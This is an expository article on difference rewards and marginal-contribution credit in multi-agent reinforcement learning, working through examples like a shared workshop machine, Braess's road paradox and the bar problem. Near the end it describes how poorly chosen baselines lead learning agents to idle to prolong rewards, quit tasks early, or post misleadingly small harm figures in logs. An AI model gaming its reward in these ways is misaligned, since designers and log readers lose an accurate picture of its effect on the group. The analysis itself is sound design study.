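# Difference rewards and marginal-contribution credit as a charge for harm to others

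## Groups of learning agents and the problem of profitable harm

A difference reward gives each member of a group of learning programs a reward equal to the change its own action made to the group's score, so any harm it does to the others is subtracted from its own reward. The idea took shape at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked how to set the rewards of many separate programs so that the system as a whole does well with little or no central control. They had data networks, satellite constellations and chemical plants in mind. Researchers now use close variants of this reward to train groups of language models. Economics has older related ideas, including pollution taxes, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments and the Shapley value.

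In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and receives a number, called its reward, in return. A joint action is the list of the actions all the agents took at one moment. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose; it usually gives each available action a probability that depends on what the agent can observe. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It tries actions and shifts its policy toward those that have produced high rewards.

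Many current systems do the shifting by policy gradient. After each try, the algorithm nudges the policy's adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. In symbols, the nudge is $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. A single nudge can easily point the wrong way, because a bad action sometimes coincides with a high reward. Averaged over many tries, though, the nudges point in the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest, which is the gradient. The more the single nudges scatter around the gradient, the longer learning takes.

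The system's designer also has a number to maximise, the group score $G$, which the early papers call world utility. It could be the traffic a network delivers or the quality of the data a set of space probes sends home. In the example that follows, it is the sum of the agents' payoffs.

In a workshop of 401 agents, one agent can take a machine that it shares with four others. If it does, it gains 5, and each of the four loses 2 by waiting. The group's total payoff $G$ changes by 5 − 8 = −3, so the designer would like the agent to leave the machine alone. Whether the agent learns to do so depends on its reward.

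### Paying each agent its own payoff

An agent whose reward is its own payoff compares 5 with 0 and learns to take the machine. Its reward does not include the 8 that the others lose. Economists call the effect of one agent's action on the payoffs of others an externality. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term to learning agents and give pollution, overfishing and traffic as the classic cases. In each, someone benefits privately without paying an appropriate cost for the harm to everyone else.

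Making the agents' payoffs add up to $G$ would not fix this problem. The payoffs in the workshop already add up to $G$, since the gain of 5 and the four losses of 2 sum to −3, but the losses still fall on agents that did not make the choice.

The harm grows when every agent has the same opportunity. Suppose each of the five agents around the machine can take it at some point in the day, with the same gain and the same delays, and that the effects add. An agent that takes the machine is 5 better off whatever the other four do, since it cannot undo the delays they cause. So all five take it, each ends the day at 5 − 8 = −3, and $G$ falls by 15. With $k$ takers $G$ falls by $3k$, so five takers is the worst possible outcome. Yet an agent that gave up the machine on its own would go from −3 to −8. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each agent has made the best choice it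 can, given the choices of the others. A situation like this, in which the pursuit of private gain leaves the whole group worse off, is usually called a tragedy of the commons.

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, state that agents whose payoffs sum to $G$ can end up minimising $G$ when each maximises its own payoff. The paper is mainly about data routing, but its clearest example uses roads. Six drivers split evenly over two routes, and each incurs a cost of 83. A new road then links the two routes, which would greatly reduce the cost for a lone driver. But when all six drivers choose their own lowest-cost path, they settle with two on each of the three possible paths, and each incurs a cost of 92. The group's cost is the sum of the drivers' costs both before and after the road opens, yet it rises from 498 to 552.

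Some ways of dividing $G$ avoid the problem. If each of the 401 workshop agents got an equal slice, taking the machine would lower the taker's reward by 3/401, less than a hundredth of a point, so the agent should leave the machine alone. Each agent's reward, however, would still be just $G$ divided by 401.

### Paying every agent the group score

Under a shared reward, which Wolpert and Tumer call by the older name "team game", every agent receives $G$. The reward of the agent at the machine now drops by 3 if it takes the machine and doesn't drop if it leaves the machine alone. A shared reward is called aligned in this literature, meaning that a change in an agent's own action raises its reward exactly when it raises $G$. In principle, then, an agent can no longer profit from harm that lowers $G$.

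Suppose that the payoffs of the other 400 agents vary independently of one another from round to round, each with a standard deviation of 2. Variances add, so the total has a variance of 400 × 4 = 1,600 and a standard deviation of 40. The agent still has to detect a drop of 3 in a total that routinely moves by 40 for unrelated reasons. It can compare the average total in rounds when it took the machine with the average in rounds when it did not. For the difference of 3 to be twice its standard error, which is a modest requirement, the agent needs about 1,400 rounds of each kind. If the group consisted only of the agent and its four neighbours, it would need about 14 of each.

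Wolpert and Tumer had already made this diagnosis in their 1999 survey. As the number of agents grows, they wrote, the effects of the others (noise) swamp the effects of any one agent (signal), and the agent learns badly or not at all. They also judged it usually infeasible to reward each router in a large network with the score of the whole network, because somebody would have to measure that score at every step and send it to every router.

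Policy-gradient learning runs into the same arithmetic. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, split the variance of one agent's gradient estimate, approximately, into two parts:

$$\text{variance} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

The first part comes from the agent's own experimenting and does not change with group size. The second comes from the other $N-1$ agents' choices and grows with the group, so the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N$. A controlled congestion game in the same paper shows that growth. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) likewise write in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared reward follows the right gradient, but each agent's update carries "every other agent's luck".

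Some problems are worse than those in which noise grows in proportion to the size of the group. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyzes a toy problem in which $N$ agents each choose between two actions. The probability that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with $N$, even though the variance of the gradient estimate shrinks. The paper calls the example somewhat artificial, and it is best read as proof that such problems exist, not as a prediction about typical ones.

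More recent work on actual systems supports this. *s$^3$* (2026), on training swarms of language-model agents, lists each agent's shrinking share in the outcome among the reasons coordination gets harder in bigger teams. In simulated drone networks, *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that the success rate under a shared reward dropped drastically as the grid grew, while a reward based on each drone's own actions held up better. The gap was smaller where tasks were dense and rewards were easy to obtain. This comparison is evidence about how hard it is to learn from a shared reward, but much weaker evidence about harm, since a reward for one's own actions is what sends the workshop agent to the machine.

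Even 1,400 rounds is optimistic, because that figure assumes the other 400 agents don't change their behavior. They are learning too, so what was true of the group a thousand rounds ago may not be true now. For this reason, the agents in Wolpert and Tumer's experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains* gave old rewards exponentially less weight. This is sensible, but it discards part of the long record that averaging requires.

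One reward is easy to learn from but teaches the wrong behavior, while the other is right but close to unlearnable in a large group. The third option is to reward each agent with its own effect on $G$. For the agent at the machine, that effect is −3 regardless of what the 396 agents elsewhere in the workshop do.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists had been working on the first half of the problem for most of the twentieth century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou distinguished the private net product of a resource from its social net product and argued that self-interest allocates resources well only where the two are equal. The remedy named after him is a tax equal to the harm. In the workshop, a tax of 8 for taking the machine would leave the agent with 5 − 8 = −3. Ng and colleagues point out that the authority levying such a tax must know the price of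 the harm fairly accurately and be able to collect the tax.

A second line of economics concerns teams, where people often cannot observe what each member did and can only divide what the team produced. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the problem using sharing rules under which the members' shares always add up to the output. Suppose that five partners share equally and that one of them can raise output by 5 through an effort that costs her 2. The effort is worth making, but her share of the result is 1, so she doesn't make it, which is known as free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that controlling free riding takes a principal who administers an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. This is awkward for a real firm, because somebody has to take the surplus or cover the shortfall.

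Wolpert and Tumer's collective intelligence programme gave the designer much more freedom. Game theory usually takes the players' payoffs as given and works out what will happen, whereas Wolpert and Tumer started with the outcome the designer wants and asked which payoffs would produce it. They compared the designer with an antitrust regulator, who has to add penalties to whatever people already want. A program has no prior preferences. Its reward is whatever the designer writes down, so the designer doesn't need auctions or similar devices to get it to reveal its preferences honestly. There is also no budget to balance, because the rewards are only numbers in a training procedure and need not sum to $G$.

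An early experiment, in Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer's *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared all three kinds of reward in a version of a well-known puzzle about a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. Each week 168 agents chose one of seven nights to go. A night with $y$ visitors contributed $y\,e^{-y/6}$ to $G$, which is highest at six visitors, so there were four times as many agents as would be ideal for the week. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and mostly chose nights with high estimates.

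The first reward divided each night's score equally among the agents who had come, so the rewards add up to $G$. A visitor's share is $e^{-y/6}$, so the emptiest night always gives the largest share, and the agents spread out until every night has 24 visitors and $G$ is about 3.1. The highest possible value of $G$ is about 13.2, which requires six visitors on each of six nights and the remaining 132 agents on the seventh. Equal shares would not sustain that arrangement, because any agent on the seventh night would get a larger share by switching to another night.

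The second reward gave every agent $G$. The third gave each agent its own effect on $G$, which the paper calls the wonderful life reward, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. Over 50 runs, the divided reward did worst and the shared reward came second. The agents rewarded for their own effect did best, converging on the optimum.

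## The difference reward and why harm lowers the agent's own score

The wonderful life reward from the bar experiment is one version of the difference reward. Write $z$ for the joint action and $z_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. The designer picks a comparison action $c$, such as staying at home, and gives the agent the reward

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c)$$

The first term is the group's actual score. The second is the score the group would have had if agent $i$ had done $c$ and all the others had acted as they did. The choice of $c$ affects how fast the agents learn, but not which action gives an agent the highest reward.

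Game theorists call the same quantity an agent's marginal contribution. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) notes that a payoff rule it uses in covering problems, where agents choose which items to secure, is equivalent to the wonderful life utility. If the group score is the total value of all secured items, each agent's reward is the value of the items that it alone has secured.

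When $G$ is the sum of the agents' payoffs $u_j$, the difference reward splits into two parts:

$$D_i(z) = \underbrace{u_i(z) - u_i(z_{-i}, c)}_{\text{change in the agent's own payoff}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \big[u_j(z) - u_j(z_{-i}, c)\big]}_{\text{change in everyone else's payoffs}}$$

The second part is the externality. For the workshop agent, with "leave the machine alone" as the comparison, the first part is 5 and the second is −8, so its reward for taking the machine is −3. The second part can also be positive. Suppose the agent could spend an hour repairing the machine, which would lower its own payoff by 2 and raise the payoff of each of its four neighbours by 1. An agent rewarded only with its own payoff would never do the repair. Under the difference reward, the repair earns −2 + 4 = 2, so the agent learns to do it.

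Wolpert and Tumer work out this split for traffic. Suppose a link costs each user $V(x)$ when $x$ travellers use it, and $k$ travellers are on it already. One more traveller raises the total cost on the link from $kV(k)$ to $(k+1)V(k+1)$, an increase of

$$(k+1)V(k+1) - kV(k) = V(k+1) + k\,\big[V(k+1) - V(k)\big]$$

The newcomer bears $V(k+1)$ itself. The rest is the extra cost to the $k$ travellers already there. Shortest-path routers minimise only the first part, even with exact information about the load on every link.

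### The new road, step by step

The same paper describes the road network in which a new road raised everyone's cost from 83 to 92. Six travellers go from one town to another. The northern route starts with a link that costs each user $10x$, where $x$ is the number of travellers using that link, and ends with one that costs $50+x$. The southern route has the same kinds of link in the opposite order. The new road runs from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one and costs $10+x$. A traveller can therefore take the first northern link, the new road and the last southern link, and avoid both $50+x$ links.

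With three travellers on each of the old routes, each trip costs 30 + 53 = 83. If one northern traveller took the new road, the first link would still have three users and cost 30, the new road would have one user and cost 11, and the last southern link would have four users instead of three and cost 40. The trip would cost 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before, so a selfish traveller switches.

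The harm this traveller does is the increase in the other five travellers' combined travel total compared with what it would be if this traveller stayed at home. In that case, the two others in the north would each have a total of 20 + 52 = 72 and the three in the south would each have 83, which makes 144 + 249 = 393. If it takes the northern route, all five others have 83 each, or 415 together, so the harm is 22. If it takes the new road, the two in the north have 30 + 52 = 82 each and the three in the south have 53 + 40 = 93 each, which makes 164 + 279 = 443, so the harm is 50.

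| The traveller's choice | Its own cost | Cost to the five others | Harm compared with absence | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern route | 83 | 415 | 22 | 105 |
| New road | 81 | 443 | 50 | 131 |

Since $G$ is the total cost with a minus sign, the traveller's difference reward is −105 on the northern route and −131 on the new road. It stays where it is. Most of the additional harm falls on the three southern travellers, who would each pay 10 more on the last link. (Absence would give a reward of 0, which beats both, but it is only the yardstick here. The traveller has to make the trip.)

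Selfish travellers end up with two on each of the three paths, each at a cost of 92. A traveller on the new road shares each of its two $10x$ links with three others, and the new road with one. It therefore adds 30 + 1 + 30 = 61 to the others' costs, for a total charge of 153. If it switches to the northern route, its own cost rises by 1, to 40 + 53 = 93, but the harm falls to 30 + 2 = 32 and the total charge to 125, so it switches. The other traveller on the new road now faces the choice in the table, with north and south exchanged, and switches to the southern route. The group's total cost drops from 552 to 524 and then to 498, which is the lowest that six travellers can achieve, with or without the new road.

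A toll equal to the harm would lead to the same choices. Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls of this kind as a special case of giving each agent a new goal.

### The alignment theorem

Switching from the northern route to the new road raised the traveller's charge by 26, from 105 to 131, and the group's total cost by the same amount, from 498 to 524. The two changes are equal for any group score and any comparison action.

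**Theorem.** Fix the actions $z_{-i}$ of the other agents. For any two actions $a$ and $a'$ of agent $i$,

$$D_i(z_{-i}, a) - D_i(z_{-i}, a') = G(z_{-i}, a) - G(z_{-i}, a')$$

**Proof.** By definition, the left-hand side is

$$\big[G(z_{-i}, a) - G(z_{-i}, c)\big] - \big[G(z_{-i}, a') - G(z_{-i}, c)\big]$$

The subtracted term $G(z_{-i}, c)$ does not depend on what agent $i$ did, because $c$ stands in the place of its action. It is therefore the same in both brackets and cancels. ∎

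In the road network, the subtracted term is 393, the total travel time of the other five if the traveller were absent. It stays the same whichever route the traveller takes.

The proof requires only that the subtracted term not depend on the agent's own move. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, conclude that any reward equal to $G$ minus such a term is aligned. The shared reward is the case in which the term is zero. Alignment therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these rewards to another, and neither do the equilibria. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) shows in a footnote that agents rewarded with their marginal contribution and agents rewarded with $G$ have the same Nash equilibria.

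Alignment concerns one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs. Wolpert and Tumer warn that some systems move quickly to the lowest possible $G$ even though they meet a requirement that might seem more natural, that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises $G$. The workshop is such a system when each agent's reward is its own payoff. Any change that raises all the payoffs also raises their sum, yet the five agents around the machine all take it and end up at −15.

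A function is an exact potential if, whenever one agent alone changes its action, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) lists the wonderful life utility among the standard ways of building a game whose potential is the designer's objective. When a joint action maximizes $G$, no agent can raise $G$ by changing its own action, so no agent can raise its own reward either. Every best outcome for the group is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a result that Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) state in general form in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*

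Unlike equal shares, the difference reward can therefore sustain the optimum in the bar experiment. An agent on the packed seventh night has almost no effect on $G$, because that night is worth almost nothing with or without the agent, so its reward is practically zero. If it became the seventh visitor on a quiet night, that night's score would fall from about 2.207 to 2.180 and the agent's reward would be about −0.027, so it stays on the packed night.

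Because $G$ is a potential, it rises with every switch if agents take turns and each switches only when doing so raises its own reward. With finitely many joint actions, the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be far below the best joint action, even though no single agent can improve on it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes a similar point about groups in which every agent has the same payoff. A central planner can treat such a group as a single decision-maker, but this doesn't determine which of several optimal joint actions separate learners will pick. Brown and colleagues describe one remedy, log-linear learning, in which a randomly chosen agent picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta D_i}$. For large $\beta$ the agent nearly always picks the best action, but its occasional mistakes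 let the group leave poor equilibria. In the long run the group spends almost all its time at the joint actions that maximise $G$.

All this assumes that each agent's reward reflects what the others are actually doing. Brown and colleagues studied an agent that can no longer see one other agent's action and must estimate its own reward. They constructed potential games in which every equilibrium can then become arbitrarily bad, whatever reasonable estimation method the agent uses, and even if the hidden agent could change the first agent's reward only slightly. A small error in an aligned reward can therefore cause a large loss to the group, though these are worst cases and the number of joint actions in the game limits the possible damage.

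### Learnability

The difference reward and the shared reward differ in how easily an agent can learn from them, which Wolpert and Tumer call learnability. Learnability is a signal-to-noise ratio. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, define it for a pair of actions as the gap between the average rewards for the two, divided by a measure of how much the reward varies with everything the agent doesn't control.

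Under the shared reward, the workshop agent needed about 1,400 rounds of each kind to detect its effect of −3. Under the difference reward, payoffs that the agent's action does not affect appear in both terms and cancel. If the delays always reduce its neighbours' combined payoff by exactly 8, the agent receives −3 every time it takes the machine, and one round is enough to detect the effect.

The subtraction does not remove all the noise from the agent's reward. Suppose each of the four neighbours needs the machine on half of all days, independently of the others, and loses 4 if it has to wait. The average harm is still 8, but the harm on a given day can range from 0 to 16. The reward for taking the machine now has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 4, while the reward for leaving it alone is always 0. The agent has to take the machine about seven times for the size of the mean to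 be twice its standard error. The remaining noise comes from the neighbours the agent affects, so it doesn't grow when the designer adds another thousand agents elsewhere in the workshop.

The difference reward can also need less information. In the bar problem, with absence as the comparison, it equals

$$y\,e^{-y/6} - (y-1)\,e^{-(y-1)/6}$$

where $y$ is the number of visitors on the agent's own night. Wolpert and Tumer point out that an agent can work this out from that one number, whereas the shared reward depends on the attendance for all seven nights. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same formula for agents choosing among sections of a beach.

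For policy-gradient learning, there is a counterpart to the alignment theorem. Replacing $G$ by $G - B$ changes the average nudge to the policy's parameters by

$$-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,B\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = -B\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

as long as $B$ does not depend on the agent's own action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. The quantity $B$ is called a baseline, and Ben-Gal and Tong draw the consequence: since every such baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was, subtracting one can help only by lowering the noise.

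Subtracting a baseline can also fail to help. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the shared reward as having a baseline of zero and gives a condition under which a counterfactual baseline does better. When the baseline is a single number, the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the square of its distance from the best baseline. If the best baseline is 100, then 70 and 130 are both big improvements on zero, but 250 is worse than subtracting nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong note that estimating the baseline adds further noise. In their experiments with language models on school mathematics problems, a group of nine agents learned faster with a contribution signal than with the shared reward, and training with that signal tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, training showed no clear difference between the rewards. We would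 expect this if the benefit comes from cancelling noise from the other agents, since a small group produces less of it.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) provides the cleanest recent test, because it changes only the reward and keeps the learning algorithm the same. Eight simulated agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random across a grid. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator replays a single step without the water or fireline the agent just applied. Groups are compared by a burn score, which measures how much of the map burns and for how long, so lower is better. On new fires, groups trained on the shared reward scored 26.6%, and groups trained on the difference reward scored 20.9%. Groups trained on a third reward, which counted the cells each agent treated next to the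 fire, scored 24.7%. The difference reward beat both others in all eight pairs of training runs.

The replay works only because both versions of the step use the same random numbers, so the subtraction cancels the effect of chance. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in each version, the subtraction combined the random variation from both instead. The variance of the difference reward became 934 times larger, and almost half of the values were negative, although suppression can never make a fire worse in this simulator.

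That same feature of the simulator limits what the experiment can show about harm. An agent's reward there is never negative, so the result supports the claims about learnability and credit for help but hardly tests the charge for harm. Agents can obstruct each other in one way, because an aircraft may not drop water next to a ground crew. But the replay keeps the original set of allowed drops, so a crew that blocks a drop isn't charged for it at that step.

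Older results agree with those of the wildfire test. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, and the group's goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, groups that learned from the shared reward were using 7.8 bins on average, and groups that learned from the wonderful life utility were using 3.5.

Difference rewards do not always work better than a shared reward. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each examine one region of a medical image and another agent combines their findings into a report. The researchers tried rewarding each regional agent with the difference between the score of the full report and the score of a report written without its findings. The results were slightly worse than with the shared reward. The researchers attribute this to the combining agent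 never having been trained on incomplete findings, so the difference reflected both the regional agent's contribution and how well the combining agent coped with an unfamiliar input.

### A price on harm

The difference reward still favours harming others when the agent gains more than they lose. If taking the machine gained the agent 6 and made the others lose 5, its reward would be +1 and it would learn to take the machine every time. The same is true if the agent gains 1,001 and the others lose 1,000. Only the total loss matters, so eight neighbours losing 1 each counts the same as one neighbour losing 8. This is correct behaviour if the designer wants the group's total to be large. A designer who thinks that some harms should never happen, whatever the gain, has to remove the action or write a penalty into $G$ that no gain can outweigh.

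A charge for harm changes the behaviour only of agents that respond to it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated a population of agents with fixed behaviour and varied the share of their expected harm that was deducted from their payoffs. As the share rose, the agents' payoffs fell, and total welfare turned negative when all the expected harm was deducted, but the interactions became no safer. Deducting harm from a score therefore achieves nothing once training has stopped, unless something else uses the score to choose among the agents. The result is not evidence against difference rewards for agents that are still learning.

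The charge also doesn't compensate anyone. In the road network with three travellers on each old route, each of the six is charged 22 for harm, 132 in total, on top of their combined trip costs of 498, but nobody receives the 132. The workshop agent's neighbours likewise get nothing from the 8 deducted from its reward, and their payoffs improve only if the agent stops harming them.

Pollution taxes also separate the two questions. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that automate jobs, a Pigouvian tax at the right rate leads the firms to automate to the jointly optimal extent whether or not they get the revenue back as a lump sum, though the rebate changes their profits. For programs in training, a missing rebate is usually harmless, since their rewards are not money. If the agents represent people or firms with real losses, the designer has to arrange compensation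 separately, without altering anyone's incentives.

The gap is larger when the victims are not part of $G$. Suppose that taking the machine raises the agent's payoff by 10 and lowers its four neighbours' combined payoff by 8, while the vibration ruins work worth 20 in the laboratory next door. If $G$ is the sum of the 401 workshop agents' payoffs, the difference reward is 10 − 8 = 2, so the agent takes the machine, although this leaves the workshop and laboratory together 18 worse off. The alignment theorem still holds, which makes matters worse, because the agents efficiently pursue a total that excludes the laboratory.

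The mathematics offers no way to detect the omission. Wolpert and Tumer stress that the designer defines the group score from outside the system. As an illustration, they suggest treating a whole economy's average gross domestic product as $G$. The difference reward would then charge only for harms that reduce measured output. The theorem would still hold if the designer put a minus sign in front of $G$, and the workshop agent would then earn 3 for taking the machine.

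Even when everyone is included, the designer has to decide how much each loss counts. Let $G$ be a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the agent's own payoff and weight $w$ on each neighbour's. Taking the machine then earns the agent $5 - 8w$. When $w = 1$ this is −3, but when $w$ is below 5/8 it is positive and the agent takes the machine. The designer can also set weights by accident. If one group records its losses in hours and another in minutes, an unadjusted sum counts the second group's delays sixty times as much.

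A designer who cares about the worst-off might set $G$ equal to the lowest payoff in the group instead of the sum of payoffs. An agent could then take 2 from each of four comfortable neighbours without lowering its own difference reward, as long as none of them fell below the group's lowest payoff. The difference reward no longer splits into own payoff and externality, and the charge covers only harm to whoever is worst off.

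*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps such choices visible by postponing them. For teams with several objectives, it calculates each agent's credit for every objective separately instead of first merging them into one score. An agent's credit is then a list of numbers, which might show that it saved time but used too much energy. In the workshop, if the two objectives are the agent's own output and its neighbours' output, the credit for taking the machine would be (5, −8). The list shows that the neighbours bear the loss, but to decide whether to take the machine, the agent still needs to know how many points of one objective are worth a point of the other.

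## Choosing what the agent is compared with

The workshop example compared taking the machine with leaving it alone, and the road example compared each route with staying at home. Many other baselines would also have given aligned rewards, by the alignment theorem, but designers mostly use one of four.

| Comparison | Baseline | Extra evaluations of $G$ per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | $G(z_{-i}, \varnothing)$ | 1 |
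| A fixed default action $c$ | $G(z_{-i}, c)$ | 1 |
| The average action $\bar a = \sum_a p(a)\,a$ | $G(z_{-i}, \bar a)$ | 1 |
| The average of $G$ over the agent's actions | $\sum_a p(a)\,G(z_{-i}, a)$ | number of actions minus 1 |

The weights $p(a)$ add up to 1. They can be equal, or they can be the agent's current probabilities of choosing each action. For 60 agents with seven actions each, the first three baselines take 60 extra evaluations of $G$ per step, and the last takes 360.

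Comparing an agent with its absence is sometimes easier to compute than the table suggests. In the bar problem, an agent needed only the attendance on its own night. But the group score has to make sense with a member missing. This can go wrong, as with the radiology team in the previous section, whose combining agent had never learned to work from incomplete findings. With language models, the designer must also decide whether absence means deleting the agent's output or sampling a new one.

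Comparing the agent's action with a default action keeps the group complete, but someone has to choose the default. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) notes that this choice can be difficult in many applications and that each agent needs its own additional simulation.

The average action is usually one that no agent could take. Wolpert and Tumer write each of an agent's three possible actions as a list with a single 1 in it, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second. Absence is then (0, 0, 0), and the average action is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). $G$ can often still be calculated from such fractions. In the bar problem, for example, a night with 8⅐ visitors has a definite score.

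Wolpert and Tumer use the average action to approximate the last row of the table with less computation. The two baselines agree when $G$ at the average action equals the average of $G$, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose an agent can set a valve to 0 or 10, and $G = -(x-5)^2$ for a setting of $x$. The average action is 5, where $G$ is 0, but both real settings give −25. Either setting therefore earns −25 when compared with the average action and 0 when compared with the average of $G$.

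A difference reward with the last baseline is the aristocrat utility, a name that loosely refers to measuring an action against the average. Wolpert and Tumer derive it as the difference reward that is easiest to learn from, under approximations that they describe as usually benign. The intuition is simple. For any given behaviour of the others, the agent's possible actions lead to several values of $G$, and their average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from them. Subtracting it removes as much as possible of what the actions have in common. (An auctioneer can construct a payment rule in the same way, by averaging over the preferences a bidder might have had.)

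### The same action with different rewards

Consider an agent with four actions. Compared with doing nothing, they change $G$ by 3, 0, −2 and −10.

| Baseline | Help (3) | Nothing (0) | Mild harm (−2) | Severe harm (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| The worst action | 13 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The best action | 0 | −3 | −5 | −13 |
| The uniform average (−2.25) | 5.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | −7.75 |

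Helping gets the highest reward in every row, and mild harm always gets 2 less than doing nothing. An agent that picks the action with the highest reward would behave the same under all four baselines. But the reward for mild harm is −2, 8, −5 or 0.25 depending on the baseline, so neither its size nor its sign alone shows whether the agent harmed the group.

The reward depends even more on circumstances when the weights match how often the agent takes each action. An agent that does severe harm 80% of the time and mild harm 20% of the time changes $G$ by −8.4 on average. When it does mild harm, it earns −2 + 8.4 = 6.4, because it has done less harm than usual. Another agent helps 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing, for an average of 2.4. When it does nothing, it earns −2.4, so it is penalized for leaving $G$ unchanged while the first agent is rewarded for lowering $G$ by 2.

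Both rewards are correct as learning signals, because the harmful agent should shift from severe harm toward mild harm and the helpful agent should idle less often. They are misleading only when something other than the choice among these actions depends on them.

### When the level matters

One such case arises when an agent can leave its task. The alignment theorem covers leaving if the designer treats it as one more action and subtracts the same baseline from the result of leaving. But an agent that has left usually stops receiving rewards, which amounts to a reward of 0 from then on.

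Suppose that while the agent stays, it can do only mild harm, which changes $G$ by −2, or severe harm, which changes it by −10, and that leaving would not change $G$. The uniform average over these two actions is −6, so mild harm earns −2 + 6 = 4. Over 100 steps the agent earns 400 while it lowers $G$ by 200. If the designer doesn't apply the formula to leaving, being away earns 0 and the agent has no reason to leave. If the designer does apply it, being away earns 0 + 6 = 6 a step, and the agent leaves. Comparing the agent with doing nothing avoids the problem, because mild harm then earns −2 a step and leaving earns 0 whether or not the formula is applied to it.

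A generous baseline, such as the worst action, can also make an agent prolong a task. Against that baseline, helping earns 13 and doing nothing earns 10. If helping finishes the job and ends the rewards, an agent that idles for one step before helping earns 23 instead of 13, and each further idle step adds another 10. A harsh baseline, such as the best action, can make an agent quit early. Against that baseline, an agent that helps nine times out of ten and otherwise does nothing averages −0.3 a step. It would earn more by quitting, even though it adds an average of 2.7 to $G$ per step.

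The uniform average also causes problems when agents are compared with each other. Suppose a designer trains many agents and keeps copies of those with the highest total reward. One agent has only two actions, helping by 3 and doing nothing, so its uniform average is 1.5 and it earns 1.5 for helping. The agent with four actions earns 2.25 for doing nothing, only because its options included a very harmful one. The designer would keep the idle agent and discard the useful one. If the baseline were doing nothing, the idle agent would earn 0 and the useful one would earn 3.

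People who read the rewards can make the same mistake. A log entry of 0.25 looks like a small contribution, even if the action behind it left the group worse off by 2. For most questions about harm, a baseline in which the agent is absent or does nothing is closer to what the reader has in mind, but neither is neutral in every job. Suppose an agent's task is to close a valve that would otherwise flood a room, causing a loss of 50. Compared with doing nothing, ignoring the valve earns 0 and closing it earns 50, so the agent still learns to close it. But the flood appears in the log as a zero, and anyone who regards neglect as harm needs a different baseline, such as the agent doing its job.

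### A reward that always averages zero

When the weights in aristocrat utility are the agent's own current probabilities $\pi(a)$, the average reward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[G(z_{-i},a) - \sum_b \pi(b)\,G(z_{-i},b)\Big] = 0$$

If the baseline is an average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often its current policy chooses each one, every policy has an expected reward of zero. An agent that always helps earns 3 − 3 = 0, and one that always does severe harm earns −10 − (−10) = 0. The reward is therefore useless as a goal. If the weights stay fixed, for instance by weighting all actions equally, better policies score higher.

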